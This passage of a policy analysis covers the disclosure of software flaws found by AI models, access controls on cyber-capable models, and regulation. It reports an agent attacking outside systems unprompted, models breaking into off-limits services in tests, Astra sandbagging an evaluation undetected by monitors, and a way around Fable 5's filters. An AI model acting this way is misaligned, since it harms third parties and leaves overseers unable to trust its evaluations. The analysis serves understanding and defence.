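The curl project instead decides by severity, handling only minor flaws in public. This relies on maintainers recognising which flaws are minor. PHP's developers knew of their problem for two years before anyone showed how serious it was. If they had discussed it openly in 2024, attackers would have had that time to look for a way to exploit it.

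On the other hand, more developers might have helped to choose a fix, and private handling still left the problem unfixed for those two years. Many of curl's minor flaws also depend on unlikely combinations of settings, which is a safer reason to handle them openly than the lack of a known attack.

### Announcing a flaw before its details

Google's Project Zero keeps the details private but announces early that a flaw exists. Under a policy it began testing in July 2025, the team publishes the names of the affected product and its maker, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Many companies build other people's software into their own products, as Apple does with curl. The notice gives them time to prepare for a fix they would otherwise learn about only when it was released.

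Lorenc's account is the strongest evidence against this policy, because the hint that reportedly led Chainguard's team to the PHP flaws contained little more than a Project Zero notice does. The policy's defenders can answer that people constantly search popular products for flaws anyway, and that a product's name doesn't reveal the kind of flaw or where it is in the code. This answer is more convincing for large products than for small ones. A notice about Windows leaves an attacker with an enormous amount of code to search, but a notice about a small library might narrow the search to a few files. For a small library, Project Zero could reduce the risk by warning only the companies that use it, though it would then have to trust more people to keep the warning secret.

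### What finders should send, and how fast

Some bounty programmes now require proof with each report, and Pesoli and colleagues want finders to prepare a fix as well. Proof can show a security team how urgent a flaw is. In the PHP case, the team was weighing the problem against other work until Calif, OpenAI and Wiz demonstrated its full impact, and then made it the top priority. Proof also helps teams filter reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, the same team published 15 CVE records and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

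However, strictly requiring an exploit would have excluded the first warning about PHP, because nobody had one in 2024. Proof can also leak, as Calif's video did. When the affected code is important, programmes could accept weaker evidence, such as a harmless crash or a clear explanation. A crash would help an attacker less than a complete exploit, though an attacker with a capable model may still be able to develop an exploit from it.

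Requiring finders to supply a fix would have helped PHP less, because its developers had several possible fixes and could not agree which would do the least damage. A finder can draft a patch for a simple mistake, but the people who support the software afterwards still have to decide how to handle compatibility.

Even well-prepared reports can arrive faster than maintainers can patch the flaws. By May 2026 Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down, while others had asked for findings immediately, without outside review. Anthropic put the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks. That probably understates the usual time, because the average excludes flaws that were still unpatched, and most were.

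When a finder paces reports, maintainers cannot fix the flaws being held back, even if attackers have already found them. But reporting a flaw sooner achieves little if it only joins a long queue, and more people then have to keep it secret. A sensible compromise is to report the most dangerous flaws immediately and let maintainers set the pace for the rest, but models often misjudge severity, so somebody has to review the findings before deciding which can wait. The finder must also protect a growing store of unfixed flaws from theft.

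### Releasing a fix before its source

A fix in public source code can reveal a flaw before users have the update, as happened with the Firefox fixes that Anthropic tested. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises developers to prepare the fix in a private copy of the project, add it to the public code only when they are ready to release, and then publish the advisory. A stricter proposal is to send users the updated program before publishing the changed source.

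Delaying the release of a fix's source code would slow capable attackers but not stop them, because they can still compare the old and new programs, as Mythos Preview did to build its exploits for Windows. Even a short delay can help if users can update automatically within hours, as many browser users can.

Keeping a fix's source private would work less well for PHP or Linux. Many users get both from distributors, who need the source to build their own packages. Giving it to them privately brings more parties into the embargo, and Chainguard was one of them. Linux's licence also requires anyone who distributes a built version to make its source available to recipients. It is easier for an open-source project to shorten the time between publishing a fix and releasing it than to hide the fix altogether.

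### Duties to report flaws to governments

Laws and official policies add other people who may have to learn of a flaw before the public does.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting duties for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Under the Act's timetable, these duties have applied since 11 September 2026, while most of its other requirements start in December 2027. A company that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

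While the EU was drafting the law, security experts objected that governments would accumulate details of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse or thieves could steal. The final version limits this danger by requiring companies to report only flaws that attackers already exploit, not every flaw that an agent finds, and by letting the authorities delay passing on sensitive details. The attempt on Amazon's decoy would probably not have triggered the reporting duty by itself, because the Act requires reliable evidence that an attacker exploited a flaw in a system without its owner's permission.

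China's rule, in force since September 2021, is much broader. Makers of network products must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rule also restricts finders from publishing details before a fix is available and from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The state could use early reports to warn operators of important systems, but it could also pass the flaws to its hackers. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by groups based in China. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not show that any particular flaw passed from the ministry to an attacker.

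When US government agencies find or acquire a flaw, representatives of several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for intelligence or police work. They do this under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose public charter dates from 2017. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, and how likely others are to discover the flaw. If they keep a flaw secret, they normally reconsider the decision each year. Some flaws are exempt from the process, for example when an agreement with the supplier of an exploit prevents disclosure.

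The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws through this process in the 2023 financial year, but not how many it kept, so outsiders can't tell how the agencies balance the two aims. If AI agents make rediscovery more common, the case for keeping a flaw would weaken. A yearly review might then come too late, because several companies could report a flaw only two months after it seemed safe to keep.

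The UK's advice concerns the people who install fixes. In May 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", according to Hendrix and Faler. The advice does not require anyone to report a flaw or to patch within a set time. The same month, Anthropic pointed to the basic protections that the centre and NIST recommend, such as requiring a second step at login and keeping detailed logs, because they help even before a patch arrives. Amazon concluded from the PHP attacks that organisations should measure their response to critical flaws on internet-facing systems in hours, instead of the 7 or 30 days that many policies allow.

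### Whether CVE records should contain less detail

Removing detail from CVE records would do little against an attacker who has the fix and a strong model, since Mythos Preview built exploits for Firefox from the changed source alone. In earlier controlled tests, the GPT-4 agent of 2024 almost always failed without the CVE description, which gives some reason to think that shorter records would hinder attackers. But that agent was far weaker than current ones, and it did not have the fix to work from.

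It would not have prevented the early attacks on PHP. GreyNoise saw scanning about five hours before the first record appeared, and Amazon saw its first attempt days earlier. By the time a record is public, attackers can often use the advisory, the code change or other people's exploits instead.

Defenders would lose more, because many of them do not have time to study the code. They need to know which versions are affected to identify the machines to update, and what conditions an attack requires to decide which to update first. For example, PHP's flaws could be exploited with default settings on one common type of server, but on another the confirmed attack depended on the website's own code. Security teams also use technical details to recognise attacks and find temporary protections. Outside researchers need them to check that a fix is complete, which the October fix for PHP was not.

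Publishing the technical details late would harm defenders less than never publishing them. The CVE record could list the affected versions, severity and protective measures at once, with an explanation of the faulty code added some weeks later. Project Zero normally waits 30 days after a timely patch before publishing technical details, and Anthropic waits about 45. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines received the patch every 27 days, about 46% of the machines would still be vulnerable after 30 days and 31% after 45.

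The delay would help most with commercial software whose source is private, because attackers have to work out the change from the compiled program. Anyone can read an open-source fix on the day of release, so there the delay would mainly slow attackers who lack the skill or the models to interpret the code. It would also slow honest researchers who lack them.

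## The debate over releasing and publicising the capability

Disclosure rules deal with one flaw at a time. Developers of the strongest models also have to decide who may use a tool that finds thousands of flaws, and how much to tell the public about it.

### How developers limit access

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it selected, starting with about 50 in April 2026, and had no plans for a general release. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The partners used the model to find thousands of severe flaws, but restricting access kept attackers from a comparable tool for only a few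 months, until anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Identity checks let developers offer the capability to far more people. OpenAI began in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security workers. Its Daybreak programme now has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for work that imitates attacks. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that the company's newest security model went to selected Red customers on 5 November. By default, the model accepts requests only from networks OpenAI has approved.

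Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers that the company introduced in October:

- Defense Access is the only tier open to individuals, such as independent researchers, maintainers and bounty hunters.
- Red Team Access is for organisations only.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that Anthropic has reviewed in depth with the US government. The Glasswing partners move into this tier.

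All three include Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, with filters that block fewer requests. Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their work, and Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse.

There is little public evidence of how well such checks work. Claude's filters blocked a researcher who writes for AppSec Santa (2026) one morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon, but one case cannot show how often the companies wrongly accept or refuse applicants. Someone who stole a verified customer's login would also pass the check, which is probably why Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to adopt phishing-resistant login by 15 December.

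Everyone else gets a model with misuse filters (Anthropic calls them classifiers). When the company released Fable 5 to the public in June, its filters passed risky security requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters would also divert some legitimate work. Filtering is difficult because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. All Claude customers are allowed to search their own source code for flaws, but anyone can copy an open-source program and claim that it is theirs.

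Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its filters, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but Anthropic still expected somebody to find one eventually.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests accepted therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. A per-request rate still understates what a patient attacker can obtain, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since variations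 on a refused request often fail for the same reason. OpenAI also has other filters behind the model's own refusals and makes the model stricter for accounts it considers risky.

Refusals by newer Anthropic models did not stop the September campaign against online shops, because the attacker could switch to other models.

Limits on users also don't stop an agent from attacking outside systems on its own, as OpenAI's agent did in July. OpenAI has since built a test that gives a model a hard task in an environment where other services are easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber broke into them in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, and that GPT-6 Cyber never did so when given safety instructions. A rate of 0.07% would still mean seven violations in 10,000 runs, although most real tasks probably offer fewer easy chances to break in.

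On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a broader pause on the general release of the company's most capable new models, known as frontier models, until it could improve its misuse filters. Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The six-week delay in that headline is separate from the release pause. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic is postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

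The pause on releases keeps new models from the public while their filters are too weak. It does not affect models already on sale or those of other developers, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. The pause suggests that the filters have real limits, because a company has little commercial reason to admit this.

### Whether the head start is worth its costs

Anthropic's main argument for restriction is that defenders need time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equal tools. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months later.

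The partners' head start of about four months was roughly as long as software makers take to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative. At that pace, a patch for a flaw reported on 7 April would have arrived between mid-July and early August. The restriction therefore gave software makers enough time to fix many flaws, but left users little time to install the patches.

Supporters can reply that staged release helps with every new model. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, defenders with early access will always have better tools than attackers who rely on open-weight models. This argument applies well to companies that can repair their own software quickly, but less well to volunteer projects, because more time to search does not help a maintainer who already has a long queue of reports.

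Another objection concerns who gets access. Axios argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, like talent and data, so Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders have the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios adds that selective access lets the two companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

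Anthropic's own estimate supports the complaint that most defenders were left out. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, and the 200 or so Glasswing partners were at most one in a thousand of these. The counterargument is that many people outside the partner organisations use the partners' software, so fixing a flaw in Windows protects users who have never heard of the model.

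Smaller maintainers have gained more access over time. Individuals have been able to apply for Defense Access since October. At the April launch, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, partly for patching. Nearly all of this support is credit for model use, but maintainers most lack time to review findings and fixes. Credits help with that only to the extent that models can do the work reliably.

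Defenders outside the United States depend on both the developer and the US government for access, because the government takes part in reviewing every new applicant for Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's government could force it to share the access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. This caution is reasonable because a state could use the tool to attack others, but hospitals and power companies in countries that Anthropic does not trust have the same flaws to fix as those elsewhere. Many defenders outside the United States do have access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the recipients.

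Restriction also makes developers' claims harder to check. Lbath and colleagues point out that outsiders can often use the most capable models only through interfaces that the developers control. Developers can reduce the problem by giving independent testers access. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. Irregular tested both and found them broadly comparable except on long tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Anthropic now has evaluators from METR and two other organisations working inside the company with much the same access as employees.

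Despite the objections, the leading American developers have all adopted some form of staged access. OpenAI restricted its own security model after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, in September. Their similar policies suggest that the companies take the danger seriously, but they also share the commercial interest that Axios describes.

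### What developers should make public

A developer can restrict access to a model while publicising what it can do, or release the model with little publicity. The effects of publication depend on how much detail it includes.

| Publication | Defenders | Attackers | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a model has the ability | a reason to prepare for more patches | a reason to try similar models | an early warning that they cannot easily check |
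| Totals and rates | an estimate of the work ahead and of how many findings are right | little practical help | figures to compare and question |
| Working methods | tools they can use | the same tools | tests that independent experts can repeat |

Announcing that a model can find vulnerabilities probably helps attackers little. By April 2026, agents had been publicly finding flaws in real software for more than a year, so attackers already had good reason to try them. The Mythos Preview announcement gave defenders a warning they could act on, and the following month the UK advised preparing for a wave of patches. Hinting at a flaw in a particular product is more dangerous than a general announcement because it narrows attackers' search.

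Totals are more useful than a bare announcement if the publisher explains what they count. Anthropic's figure of 23,019 findings would have been misleading without the much smaller number that outside firms had assessed. Publishing figures also lets outsiders find problems with them. VulnCheck could challenge Anthropic's ledger because Anthropic had published an entry for each finding, without exposing the details of unfixed flaws.

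The hardest decision is whether to publish working methods. In tests by Galea Curmi and Wilde, detailed security guidance helped the open-weight GLM-5.1 far more than the stronger GPT-5.5. If that pattern is typical, published methods give the most help to people with weaker models, including volunteer maintainers who cannot get access to a restricted model and attackers who use open-weight ones.

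Supporters of publishing methods can argue that other researchers need them to repeat a result, and that criminals will develop their own anyway. Opponents can answer that many attackers lack the skill and money to develop a good method. Anthropic has taken a middle course by giving the tools it built for Glasswing partners to trusted security teams on request. This limits misuse, but the company again decides who counts as trusted.

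Critics also accuse developers of using their warnings as marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that talking about risks gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (steering rules to a company's own advantage). In November, when Anthropic had been on the stock market for 11 days, its shares rose on the news that it had paused the release of its next model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

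Anthropic has a commercial interest in the warnings, but that doesn't determine whether they are true. The Mythos Preview findings that outside firms and Mozilla confirmed are much better evidence than the announcement or the share price. Anthropic's reply to the charge is, in effect, that defenders have to start before similar models spread, and they can't do that if nobody tells them about the capability.

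How developers and journalists word a warning also matters. Hendrix and Faler counted at least 25 names for the flood of flaws, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief for vulnerability response at CISA, said in August that people find it harder to act on a serious threat with an unserious name, especially when others describe it as unsolvable. Her objection to alarming language does not weaken the case for early warning.

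### Cyber thresholds in developers' safety policies

Some developers have written rules about how capable a model may become before it needs stronger protection. The top level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is called Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
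- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end.

The first condition is almost exactly autonomous vulnerability discovery plus exploitation. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and slowed the model's development and release. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached it, the first OpenAI model to do so.

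Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the training data had included some of the answers. It therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs scripts. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two zero-days. When experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, it escaped the browser's sandbox and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

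OpenAI made Astra broadly available on 3 September, two days after concluding that the model had reached the top threshold, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It had decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced security functions. Reaching the threshold therefore changes the conditions of release, and the developer decides whether it has met them.

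Lbath and colleagues note that developers mostly assess such thresholds through their own evaluations. A developer could set the standard too low or interpret "many well-protected systems" generously. The tests may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitoring systems detecting it. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra would do this without being told to. Still, the finding makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

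### Government testing and proposed rules

In the United States, developers have mostly submitted to government testing voluntarily. US officials helped test Fable 5's filters before its release, and OpenAI chose to tell the White House about Astra's delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require tests for cybersecurity risks, among others. In November he also proposed that the government block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

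On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

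Anthropic says the order gave no specific reason. It understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's filters, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders have only the company's account of this. If that account is accurate, the government treated a use that defenders need every day as dangerous. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It has since released newer versions of both models.

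Judging by their reported terms, none of the main American and international measures current in December 2026 is specifically about vulnerability discovery. The last column of the table gives each measure's closest connection to it.

| Measure | Status | Main terms | Connection to vulnerability discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | voluntary | internal safety teams and outside auditors | auditors could examine misuse filters |
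| FRONTIER Act | proposed | evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | evaluations could include finding flaws |
| MONITOR Act | proposed | government approval before an advanced model's release | approval could depend on security tests |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | liability could cover agents that break into outside systems |
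| House chairs' report | recommendations | no Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure | limits who deploys the models, not who attacks with them |
| Paris Call | voluntary | outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | alerts could cover attacks by agents |

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is hard to know how closely an auditor would examine a model's ability to find software flaws.

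The three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Of their terms, the liability provision in the SAFE AI Act best fits the attacks that OpenAI's agents carried out in July.

The Republican chairs of two House committees published their report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. According to The Record, they see a security risk in American companies' growing use of these models and want the country to build up its own open models. Banning Chinese models from sensitive infrastructure might prevent some hidden dangers, but criminals could still download them. A ban could also take cheap tools away from defenders, since open-weight Chinese models have found flaws with few false reports. Better American open models would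 replace those tools, but attackers could download them too.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The European rules on reporting exploited flaws address vulnerabilities much more directly than any of these measures, but they apply to the makers of flawed products and do not restrict who may search for flaws. The American bills would restrict models, but they may come late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind closed ones, anyone will by then be able to download models more capable than the best closed models on sale when the law passed.
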